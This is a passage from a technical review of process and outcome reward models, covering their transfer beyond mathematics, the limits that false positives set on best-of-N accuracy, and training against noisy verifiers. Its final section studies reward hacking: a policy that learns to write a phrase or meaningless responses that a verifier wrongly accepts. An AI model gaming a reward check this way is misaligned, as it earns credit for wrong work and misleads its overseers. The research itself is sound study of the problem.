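| Policy | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Any of 16 right |
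|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |

Both PRMs were still much better than a majority vote, so step verifiers can work outside mathematics after training on other subjects. But the discriminative ORM did as well without step labels, and the generative ORM did best with all three policies. The same general pattern held with two other base models.

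The researchers also tested these verifiers, without further training, on GPQA-Diamond, medical exam questions from MedQA and law exam questions from LEXam. The generative ORM did best of the four on GPQA-Diamond. In medicine and law, both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on one policy's solutions and roughly tied with it on the other's.

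"Outcome" is a slightly misleading name for the best-performing verifier. It is instructed to check the solution step by step, as a PRM would, but it gives a single verdict at the end. It can therefore accept a solution after finding an error that it judges doesn't affect the answer. It is also slow, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution when it writes ten checks, compared with 0.0005 seconds for a discriminative verifier.

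All of these results, like Lightman's percentages, measure only whether the final answer is right. On a ten-option question, a policy can get the right answer by luck or by eliminating options for bad reasons.

Lee and colleagues offer three explanations for the PRMs' weaker results: noisy labels, solutions that recover from an error, and the length of solutions.

### Noisy labels

The mathematics PRMs were trained on human labels, while the multi-subject PRMs were trained on labels from a language model. Any difference in their performance may therefore reflect the source of the labels as well as the subjects they were trained on.

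Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K to measure the effect of noise. The noise made the discriminative PRM much worse but had little effect on the generative PRM. One likely reason is that the generative PRM's developers filter its training data. A larger model writes out checks of each solution, and the developers keep a check only if its verdicts match the labels. A competent check will usually disagree with a flipped label, so this filter removes many of the flips.

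Random flips only roughly approximate a labelling model's errors, though. A model that has learned a legal doctrine incorrectly will mislabel every step that uses it, and a second model with the same error will assign the same wrong labels.

To test more directly whether label noise explains the gap, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the multi-subject solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, best-of-16 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6% for the discriminative PRM and from 64.3% to 64.8% for the generative one, still far below the generative ORM's 70.0%. However, a parsing problem meant that only about 60% of the labels were replaced, and nobody measured whether Gemini's labels were more accurate, so noise may still explain a large part of the gap.

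The filter also skews the generative PRM's training data toward shorter solutions. It keeps a generative ORM's written check if its one verdict is right, but it keeps a generative PRM's check only if it matches the label on every step up to the first error. Longer solutions create more chances for a mismatch, so more of their checks are removed. The filter kept 51% of the ORM's checks and 28% of the PRM's, and only 13.5% of the PRM's in engineering. The generative PRM therefore trained mostly on shorter solutions than those it later evaluated, and it tended to do worst in the subjects where this difference was largest.

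The results with a looser filter cast doubt on that explanation. The share of checks that survived rose from 28% to 45.5%, and the mismatch in length shrank by about a third, but accuracy rose by only about half a point. Either the remaining mismatch matters a great deal or something else is limiting the generative PRM's accuracy.

### Errors that the solution corrects

Suppose a solution states that 7 × 8 = 54, then writes "that should be 56" and continues correctly. A PRM that takes the minimum step score will give the whole solution the score of the incorrect step, although a person would probably accept the solution.

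Process reward models (PRMs) seldom learn to recognise when a step corrects an earlier mistake, because their training data leave such corrections out. Zeng's labelling instructions allow a good step to do this, but the researchers then discarded every step after the first bad one. Other developers label all those later steps as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) similarly notes that existing PRMs don't explicitly model flexible transitions between states of reasoning.

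Lee and colleagues tested the effect on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which they call "aha" solutions. These make up 15.3% of the benchmark. Both kinds of PRM were bad at recognising that the answers were right, and were worse with a 7-billion-parameter base model than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The ORMs did better, and improved with the larger base model.

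To test whether the ORMs had memorised answers and were ignoring the reasoning, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. The ORMs' scores dropped sharply, so the models were using the reasoning.

But 15.3% of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions is about 521, the number that Zhang and colleagues used to test whether PRMs catch errors behind right answers. These are evidently the same solutions, but Zhang's group counted it as a success when a PRM found the wrong step, while Lee's group counted it as a failure when a PRM rejected the solution.

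The right scoring depends on the target, but the ProcessBench labels don't show that the errors in these solutions were corrected. Some may have been, while other solutions may have reached the right answer by luck or because a second mistake cancelled the first. Among Yeadon's physics solutions with right answers, only 8 of the 24 errors were later repaired or were in abandoned attempts. If ProcessBench is at all similar, PRMs judged the argument correctly in many of the rejections that Lee and colleagues count against them.

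### Longer solutions

Even a very accurate step verifier will reject many long solutions if it requires every step to pass. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and that its errors are independent. A sound solution with 5 steps passes 90% of the time, but one with 50 steps passes with probability

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

If the verifier also accepts 30% of wrong steps, a 50-step solution with one wrong step passes about 11% of the time. Youden's J for whole solutions, the pass rate for sound solutions minus the pass rate for flawed ones, is then 0.36 − 0.11 = 0.25. For 5-step solutions, J is 0.63. The verifier judges steps equally well in both cases, but it is much worse at separating sound solutions from flawed ones when they are long.

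A verifier's errors are probably not independent in practice. A verifier that misreads a piece of notation may reject ten steps in one solution and none in the next. More than 36% of sound solutions would then pass, because the same number of false rejections would be concentrated in fewer solutions.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider a PRM that multiplies its step scores, and define its error as the difference between the logarithm of its score and the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is correct. They assume that

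- a correct final step implies that every earlier step was correct;
- the PRM's errors vary randomly by at least some minimum amount per step, on average;
- errors on distant steps are uncorrelated, and errors on nearby steps cancel only partly.

Under these assumptions, the PRM's expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The same holds for a generative PRM, which has extra random variation from sampling its written checks. An ORM's expected squared error stays below a fixed limit that doesn't depend on length.

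The result for PRMs is sound, but the ceiling for ORMs follows almost directly from the assumption that the random part of an ORM's error is bounded however long the solution is. That assumption may be false, since a long solution gives an ORM, like a PRM, more to misread. The first assumption also rules out solutions that recover from an error, so the theorem can't support the part of the explanation that concerns them. In the experiments, the researchers took the minimum step score instead of the product, although they report that this made little difference. The theorem also concerns the error in a score, not how often best-of-N picks a wrong answer.

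The experimental evidence is mixed. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by length, from 1 or 2 steps up to 162, both PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at judging the longer ones. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and a verifier's gain over a majority vote was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, +0.32 for the discriminative ORM and +0.40 for the generative ORM.

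With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation passes that threshold, and its training data was missing many of the long solutions. The discriminative PRM's gain did not visibly vary with length across subjects. Length therefore seems to handicap PRMs when they judge individual solutions, but it explains less well why they do better in some subjects than in others.

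### Transfer to code

Mathematics PRMs transfer well to at least one other field, programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming problems, both from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used each PRM to choose among programs on four coding benchmarks, and the table shows the average of the four scores. The choice was among eight programs for the first two policies and four for the last.

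| Policy | Single program | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

In the 12 comparisons, the mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight, tied in two and did worse in two. This may be partly because the code PRM was not very good. The mathematics data combined human labels from PRM800K with labels from *Math-Shepherd*, and the researchers kept only the labels on which several language models agreed. A language model produced the code labels. The experiment therefore shows that a mathematics PRM can help with code, but a PRM trained on well-labelled code might still do better.

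Code also resembles mathematics more than law does. Code and mathematics both involve exact definitions and long chains of small deductions, and a verifier can often judge a step from the written text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other fields.

They also examined what the PRM had carried over by measuring how similarly two responses activate a language model's parameters. The mathematics and code solutions that the PRMs selected were more similar to each other (30.95) than unselected ones were (26.75). In one example, the PRM gave higher scores to responses that included a pause to reconsider. This suggests that the PRM was responding partly to a general pattern of reasoning, which would help it in any subject where good solutions follow the same pattern.

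### Reasoning models write differently

Relying on such patterns becomes a weakness when the policy's writing changes. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs with seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of ordinary mathematics models, but they did not improve, and sometimes worsened, those of reasoning models, which write long solutions with pauses and changes of direction.

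To find out why, the researchers examined Qwen's mathematics PRM with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can try to interpret. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than to mathematical content. The features may not contribute equally to the PRM's verdicts, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much those verdicts depend on formatting. Still, sensitivity to formatting could explain why a PRM might fail on a familiar subject when the solutions look unfamiliar.

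The finding fits Chen's results, where the mathematics PRM added 4.7 points to a majority vote for the smallest policy but only 1.1 for QwQ, a reasoning model. There were only four QwQ programs to choose from, which also limits the gain. Zeng and colleagues report a slightly more encouraging result in law, which they describe as preliminary: VersaPRM brought a small improvement when it chose among 16 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

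### Judging coherence instead of facts

A PRM for many subjects would be easier to build if it could ignore the facts of each subject and judge only whether one step follows from another. *ContextPRM* (2025) tries something close to this. The model reads only the question, the previous step and the current one, rather than all the steps so far. Its developers also had GPT-4o-mini relabel Zeng's training data with instructions that emphasise misreadings, logical fallacies and irrelevant steps. Under the new labels, a quarter of the solutions previously labelled entirely correct contained an error.

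In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, ContextPRM added 6.5 points to a majority vote, and VersaPRM added 2.2. Zeng and colleagues report 3.3 points for VersaPRM in these subjects with 16 solutions per question, so the size of the lead may depend on the set-up. In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. Outside mathematics, each of the two changes alone added only about one point, but together they added 4.3.

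The developers also trained versions on one subject at a time. Results across all subjects improved by 3.6 points after training on psychology, 3.4 on philosophy, 1.7 on physics and 1.2 on history. The developers attribute the difference to how much each subject requires logic rather than factual knowledge. That explanation seems doubtful for psychology, and history had only 81 training questions.

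Checking only for coherence can't reveal a false premise. For example, "Biotin is required for breaking down fatty acids by beta-oxidation; therefore the answer is biotin" is coherent, but the vitamin required is riboflavin. ContextPRM nevertheless scored two versions of this statement at 0.01 and 0.003, while VersaPRM scored both above 0.98.

ContextPRM could do so because it doesn't test coherence alone. Its labels also count factual errors as bad steps, and its base model learned many facts before this training. In another of the developers' successes, the question asks what a writer called Shapiro claims about illegal drug use, and the solution begins by attributing the wrong claim to him. ContextPRM scored that step 0.04. Nothing in the question shows what Shapiro claimed, so the score must have come from knowledge of some kind or from a lucky guess.

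ContextPRM also checks facts inconsistently. In a solution about plant communities, it gave a score of 0.11 to the false statement that fast-colonising species have low levels of reproduction. Three steps later, it gave 0.99 to the opposite mistake, that slow-colonising species have high levels of reproduction.

In one legal question, three friends get into a fight with a sports fan. One punches him and one hits him with a bottle, but he doesn't know who used the bottle. The question is whether he can recover damages for his head injury from the man who punched him. The reference answer is yes, because the men were acting in concert, which can make each liable for what the others did. One solution gave the answer as no because he can't prove who swung the bottle. ContextPRM scored the statement of that argument 0.98 and the conclusion that follows from it 0.49. The argument would be coherent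 if direct causation were the only basis for liability, so detecting the error requires knowing that there are others.

The developers picked these few examples to illustrate successes and failures, so they don't give an error rate. They do show that a verifier for law or medicine needs knowledge of the subject, whatever its developers train it to look for. Zeng and colleagues found the same when they trained PRMs on their multi-subject data. The PRM that started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than the one that started from a general Llama model, which they attributed to Qwen's weaker general knowledge.

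### Experts in medicine and law

More knowledgeable base models should reduce that problem, but developers still need reliable step labels, and in specialised subjects those require expensive experts. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such effort, MedThink-Bench. Two physicians independently annotated each medical question to produce a list of the reasoning steps that lead to the answer. A judge model then checks whether the evaluated model's explanation supports each step.

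This shows whether an explanation includes the reasoning that physicians consider necessary. It doesn't directly check the policy's own steps, so an explanation could support every step on the list and add a dangerous false statement without losing any marks. *MedPRMBench* (2026) comes closer to testing what a PRM does, because it asks verifiers to mark each step of a clinical argument as correct or as containing a clear medical or logical error.

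Medicine at least has some agreed procedures. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a policy with rewards based on the stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. The reward for a search step depends on how well it finds evidence, and a step that follows a successful search also has to appraise and apply what the search found. A judge can check whether the policy followed these stages even when doctors would disagree about the treatment. However, a step can follow the procedure and still be medically wrong.

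Legal reasoning often has no such sequence. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) rewards a policy for identifying the factors that should affect a sentence. Some are objective, such as the amount of money at stake or the number of offences. Others, such as the defendant's attitude towards confessing, require judgement, so competent lawyers might assess them differently. Collecting more expert labels would help measure that disagreement but not remove it.

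Even people who compare legal answers may give little weight to the reasoning. For short outputs, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tells annotators to compare mainly the final outputs and to look at the reasoning only when those outputs are close in quality. A verifier trained on such preferences would learn little about which legal arguments are valid.

VersaPRM's large gain in law should be interpreted with caution, because MMLU-Pro's law questions each have one official answer, even on points a lawyer might dispute. One example in Lee's training data asks whether a court should admit a neighbour's testimony that a man "always crosses the street outside the crosswalk". The solution's answer is yes, because the testimony is evidence of a habit. The written check includes a doubt about whether the neighbour's observations show enough regularity to count as a habit, and a comment that some jurisdictions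 require more, but it accepts every step. If it had reached the opposite verdict, the filter would have discarded it for disagreeing with the label, however good its legal argument was.

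## What does a false positive cost when a verifier picks the answer?

Each extra sample in best-of-N sampling is another chance for the policy to solve the problem, but also for the verifier to accept a wrong solution. If the verifier ever accepts wrong solutions, extra samples can raise accuracy only up to a limit.

### The limit on best-of-N

Take a verifier that only accepts or rejects. The policy writes N solutions to one problem, and the user gets a random one of those the verifier accepts, or any solution if it rejects them all. The chance that the verifier accepts a given solution is

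$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

where the first term covers right solutions and the second covers wrong ones. The chance that it accepts at least one of the N solutions is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. An accepted solution is right with a probability equal to the verifier's precision. Best-of-N accuracy therefore tends to

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

The table compares a perfect verifier with one that accepts every right solution (β = 0) and a tenth of the wrong ones (α = 0.1).

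| Chance that one solution is right | Verifier | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | 20% | 52% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| p = 0.2 | perfect | 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| p = 0.02 | α = 0.1 | 2% | 7% | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| p = 0.02 | perfect | 2% | 8% | 28% | 73% | 100% |

On the harder problem, wrong solutions outnumber right ones by 49 to 1, so a tenth of the wrong solutions is still about five times the number of right ones.

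Agrawal and colleagues derive the same formula in their work on PRISM and conclude that false positives cap accuracy while false negatives only slow the search. Their theorem covers verifiers with false positives but no false negatives (α > 0, β = 0) and verifiers with no false positives (α = 0, β < 1). In the second case, every accepted solution is right, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. But many verifiers make both kinds of error, and then false negatives lower the limit on accuracy too. If the verifier in the table also rejected half of the right solutions, its limits would fall from 71% to 56% and from 17% to 9%.

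The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Accepting half as many right solutions halves the odds that an accepted solution is right, and so does accepting twice as many wrong ones. When both error rates are low, it still makes sense to reduce the false positive rate α before the false negative rate β. A verifier with α = β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 9. Halving α raises that to 18, while halving β raises it only to 9.5. Youden's J doesn't reflect this difference. With p = 0.2, a verifier with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3 has an accuracy limit of 64%, and one with the two rates swapped has a limit of 43%, though J is 0.6 for both.

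The derivation assumes that the N solutions are independent draws from the policy and that p, α and β are the rates for this particular problem. It doesn't require the verifier's errors to be random. If the verifier always accepts one specific bad argument, α is the share of the policy's wrong solutions that use it.

But averages over many problems can mislead. Suppose that p is 0.38 and α is 0 on half of the problems, and p is 0.02 and α is 0.2 on the other half. The averages, 0.2 and 0.1, give a limit of 71%. The true limits are 100% and 9%, or 55% overall. Errors do cluster this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight solutions to the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

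### Writing programs until one passes

In 2024, researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong model by writing programs until one passed the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended test suites to check the programs it accepted.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. The researchers call this share the false positive rate, but it isn't α. For several models, the accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so unlimited sampling could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. The extended tests also reject some working programs, as the inspections of MBPP showed, so the true shares of wrong programs may be smaller.

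Programs accepted on later attempts were also more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model based on the HumanEval results of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a probability p = 0.87 of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest as hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept a wrong program with probability α = 0.25 and never reject a correct one (β = 0). In this model, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Most easy tasks are finished after one attempt, so most later attempts are at hard ones.

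Stopping early can therefore be better even if computation is free. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. When the penalty was smaller, some models, including the Code Llama ones, could benefit from many more attempts, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

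### Why the highest scores matter most

When a verifier scores N sampled solutions and the highest score wins, the winner comes from an ever smaller group of top-scoring solutions as N grows. The verifier's accuracy within that group therefore limits how often the selected answer is correct.

Suppose a verifier gives whole-number scores up to 10, and the policy solves a problem 20% of the time. The verifier gives 9 or 10 to 90% of right solutions and only 10% of wrong ones. But it gives a 10 to 1% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, so a solution that scores 10 is no more likely to be right than a random sample. Best-of-N is then right 63% of the time with 10 samples, 39% with 100 and 20% with 1,000. With 1,000 samples, at least one almost always scores 10, and picking it is no better than taking a single sample.

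Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general result. Each possible cut-off score has its own α and β. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots 1 − β against α as the cut-off moves, and the strictest cut-offs lie near the origin. Write β(a) for the false-negative rate at the cut-off where the false-positive rate is a. If scores are continuous, best-of-N accuracy is

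$$1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1\big[(1-p)(1-a)+p\,\beta(a)\big]^{N-1}\,da$$

The integral adds up the ways a wrong solution can win. The expression in square brackets is the chance that one other solution scores lower than the wrong one, and all N − 1 others must score lower. When N is large, raising the bracket to the power N − 1 leaves almost nothing except where a is near zero, which is where the scores are highest.

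If the curve starts at the origin with slope s, accuracy tends to

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-p)}$$

This is the accept/reject limit with s in place of (1 − β)/α. The slope s is how many times as common the very highest scores are among right solutions as among wrong ones. In the example s is 1, so the limit is p. If some right solutions score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

A test with few samples reveals little about these scores. A second verifier that gave 9s instead of 10s but was otherwise identical would be right 66% of the time with 10 samples, close to the first verifier's 63%. With 1,000 samples, it would be right 69% of the time, while the first would be right 20% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a verifier's accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as the number of samples grows, then for any number of samples there are two other verifiers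 that match its accuracy as closely as desired up to that number but have limits of 0% and 100%.

If a higher verifier score never makes a solution less likely to be right, accuracy can't fall as the number of candidate solutions (N) grows. Even then, small tests can't rule out accuracy eventually reaching 100%.

The researchers checked the theory on individual GSM8K questions, using 1,000 solutions to each. On one question, several verifiers performed almost identically with up to three samples, then diverged. The formula's predictions were very close, but the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same solutions they used to simulate best-of-N, so they did not test the formula on new data. Across the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3 verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters also performed equally well with few samples, then diverged with more.

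### Stronger policies make more convincing mistakes

A verifier's α also depends on which policy wrote the solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. To compare policies fairly, they used only problems that every policy had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution per problem from each policy.

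In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The trend held for nearly all verifiers in all three fields, and for two reasoning models that the researchers tested separately. In the cases they examined, wrong solutions from weak models contained contradictions, while those from strong models contained an early mistake followed by steps consistent with it.

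Incorrect labels may account for some of the trend. When a strong policy disagrees with the reference answer, the reference is more likely to be wrong, and if it is, a verifier that accepts the solution is correct. Zhou and colleagues used several answer checkers and two language models to avoid mislabelling equivalent answers, but these checks don't correct a wrong reference.

If the two values of α applied to a problem that each model solves half the time, the best-of-N limit would be at most 76% for the Llama model and 55% for the Qwen model, even with β = 0. Verification would then add at most 26 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Qwen.

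Zhou and colleagues measured these gains directly. For each problem, they had a verifier filter 64 solutions and calculated the share of the remaining solutions that were correct, which estimates the best-of-N limit. On fairly easy math problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. When Qwen2.5-72B generated the solutions, filtering with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B added at most about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

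This is compatible with Stroebl's finding that weak models have a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. A weak model makes so many mistakes that they can account for more of what the verifier accepts, even if they are easier to reject. The two studies also used different verifiers, and Stroebl's fixed set of tests isn't affected by how convincing a program looks.

Difficulty mainly affected β, the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi report from this study that a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Hard problems therefore lower the best-of-N limit both because the model solves them less often (a smaller p) and because the verifier rejects more of its correct solutions (a larger β).

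### When the verifier guides the search

In best-of-N, a false positive can make the verifier pick a wrong solution, but any correct solutions are still among the candidates. In a guided search, it can also prevent correct solutions from being generated, because each step builds on the ones already chosen. If the verifier scores a wrong second step above the valid alternatives, the search may drop those alternatives. Every later candidate then builds on the mistake unless the policy corrects it.

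Agrawal and colleagues argue that false negatives do less harm here than false positives because they only make the search explore more. That is true if the verifier still accepts another valid candidate. If it rejects every valid candidate at some step, the search fails just as surely as it would after a false positive.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that verifier-guided search beat repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH when the number of samples was small, but its advantage shrank as the number grew, and it eventually did worse. The pattern appeared with two 7-billion-parameter policies, and with both process reward models and verifiers that predict the outcome. The paper attributes the decline to verifiers ranking candidates wrongly.

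Agrawal and colleagues replaced Qwen's process reward model with a version they had trained on pairs of right and wrong steps. On 100 MATH problems, AIME 2024 and a set of coding problems, accuracy rose by up to 22% in guided search and up to 33% in best-of-N. The gains were especially large with a Llama policy, whose solutions were less familiar to the verifier than a Qwen policy's. The new verifier also rejects more correct steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fewer false positives. The results also give little support to the idea that false positives do more harm in guided search than in best-of-N, since the largest gain came in best-of-N.

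Both experiments also chose the final answer by weighted vote, so the limits above don't apply to them directly. If all right solutions share one answer, the verifier with α = 0.1 and β = 0 accepts that answer in 20% of samples when p = 0.2, and accepts wrong answers in 8%. With enough samples, the right answer is almost certain to win the vote. When p = 0.02, the verifier accepts the right answer in 2% of samples and wrong answers in 9.8%. The right answer then wins only if each wrong answer gets less than 2%, as it would if the wrong votes were split equally among five answers. Voting therefore protects against false positives spread over many answers, but not against a common wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

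Small scoring errors can also build up during a guided search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and should sample evenly from all strings without a *c*. The verifier correctly gives zero to any string containing a *c*, but scores strings ending in *a* slightly too high. If those scores are 10% too high, the model picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, the difference is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, while chance alone would typically shift the count by only about 50. The sample is badly skewed even though every string meets the requirement.

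To stop verifier errors from building up with length, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which lets the search erase steps as well as add them, with probabilities that depend on the verifier and the policy. The search can then go back when the verifier detects a bad step only after the next one. They prove that VGB prevents this build-up for a broad class of verifier errors. It also matched the intended distribution better than simpler methods when generating balanced brackets and Python test cases. They did not test it on mathematical reasoning, and it can't make up for a verifier that wrongly accepts the finished solution.

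## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect verifier?

Training against a verifier makes the policy more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepted, so the verifier's mistakes can change the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a false positive can cause a wrong answer to be selected, but it leaves the policy unchanged. As training changes the policy, its outputs may trigger more verifier mistakes or fewer. The harm depends largely on whether the policy can learn to trigger these mistakes.

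### Random errors

The simplest case is a verifier that accepts every wrong output with the same probability α and rejects every correct one with the same probability β. Correct outputs then earn an average reward of 1 − β, and wrong ones earn α. GRPO's formula divides that difference by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, so the gap in average advantage is

$$E[A \mid \text{correct}] - E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{(1-\beta)-\alpha}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

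The same algebra lay behind Wen's proof about valid reasoning, where a perfect answer check played the part of a noisy verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into a model of training. If p is the share of the policy's outputs to a problem that are correct and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of the model p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

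Only J can be negative here, so its sign determines the direction of learning. When J is above zero, p rises towards 1. When J is zero, p drifts at random. When J is below zero, wrong outputs receive more reward on average than correct ones, and p falls towards 0. The policy also has to solve the problem occasionally, because if p is exactly 0, it stays there.

The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit tests as accurate and randomly flipped the verdicts at rates they chose. The model wrote eight programs per problem and trained for 1,410 steps. Before training, it solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. The last column of the table gives the result after training, averaged over five runs. The fourth column gives the advantage gap at the start of training, calculated from GRPO's formula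 for groups of eight and a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time.

| α | β | J | Advantage gap at the start | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.26 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.38 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.19 | 0.2% |

The policy learned when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that random noise affects how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, so a developer with a noisy verifier can compensate by training longer. The experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about the final outcome, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data. The researchers say they remain agnostic about where the noisy runs would have ended up.

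### Which random error costs more?

With the two verifiers at J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when the verifier made only false negatives and 14.6% when it made only false positives. That difference is only about eight problems out of 594, but J alone predicts no difference.

Rad and colleagues link the difference in performance to how fast the remaining errors disappear late in training. In their model, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier makes no false negatives and 1/t if it makes some, where t is training time. But the verifier with only false positives did worse, even though the model gives it the faster rate.

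The σ in the formula is a better explanation. At the start, the strict verifier accepts about 4% of outputs and the lenient one 74%. Rewards vary less when nearly all of them are zero, so σ is 0.19 for the strict verifier and 0.44 for the lenient one, and dividing by the smaller number gives a larger advantage gap. Small groups offset much of this effect, because about 73% of the strict verifier's groups of eight contain no accepted program and provide no signal. The strict verifier still does better, as the table shows.

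By the same formula, the order reverses once the policy solves more than half of its problems, and false positives would then do less harm than false negatives at equal J. So for random errors, the advice to worry more about false positives probably applies mainly to hard problems.

Longer training may also fail to make up for noise when the objective penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the policy, as GRPO's full objective does. Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off in their experiments. Their model predicts that with the penalty on, p settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference copy. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward, so the policy ends up less accurate however long it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with such a penalty and a fixed training budget, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.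 Other unusual settings in the study may account for part of that loss.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Real verifiers seldom err at random. The label checker in Helff's train puzzles accepted every list of labels, and Huang's fine-tuned verifier accepted the meaningless responses that the policy had learned to write. If a verifier accepts outputs of some kind with probability a, and the group's mean reward is μ, their average advantage is

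$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

With random errors, a equals α for every wrong output. A systematic error can make a equal to 1 for some wrong outputs and 0 for the rest. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are correct and one of the 50 wrong ones contains a phrase that always makes the verifier accept the output. Then α is 0.02 and J is 0.98, which looks excellent, but the wrong output with the phrase gets an advantage of +0.98, the same as a correct one. If the policy learns to use the phrase every time, α becomes 1 and J becomes 0, so the policy can learn nothing more from the verifier.

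In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors of this kind to study their effects. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so that they could always compare the verifier's reward with the true one. They trained Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion) for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 new sums.

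| Verifier used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
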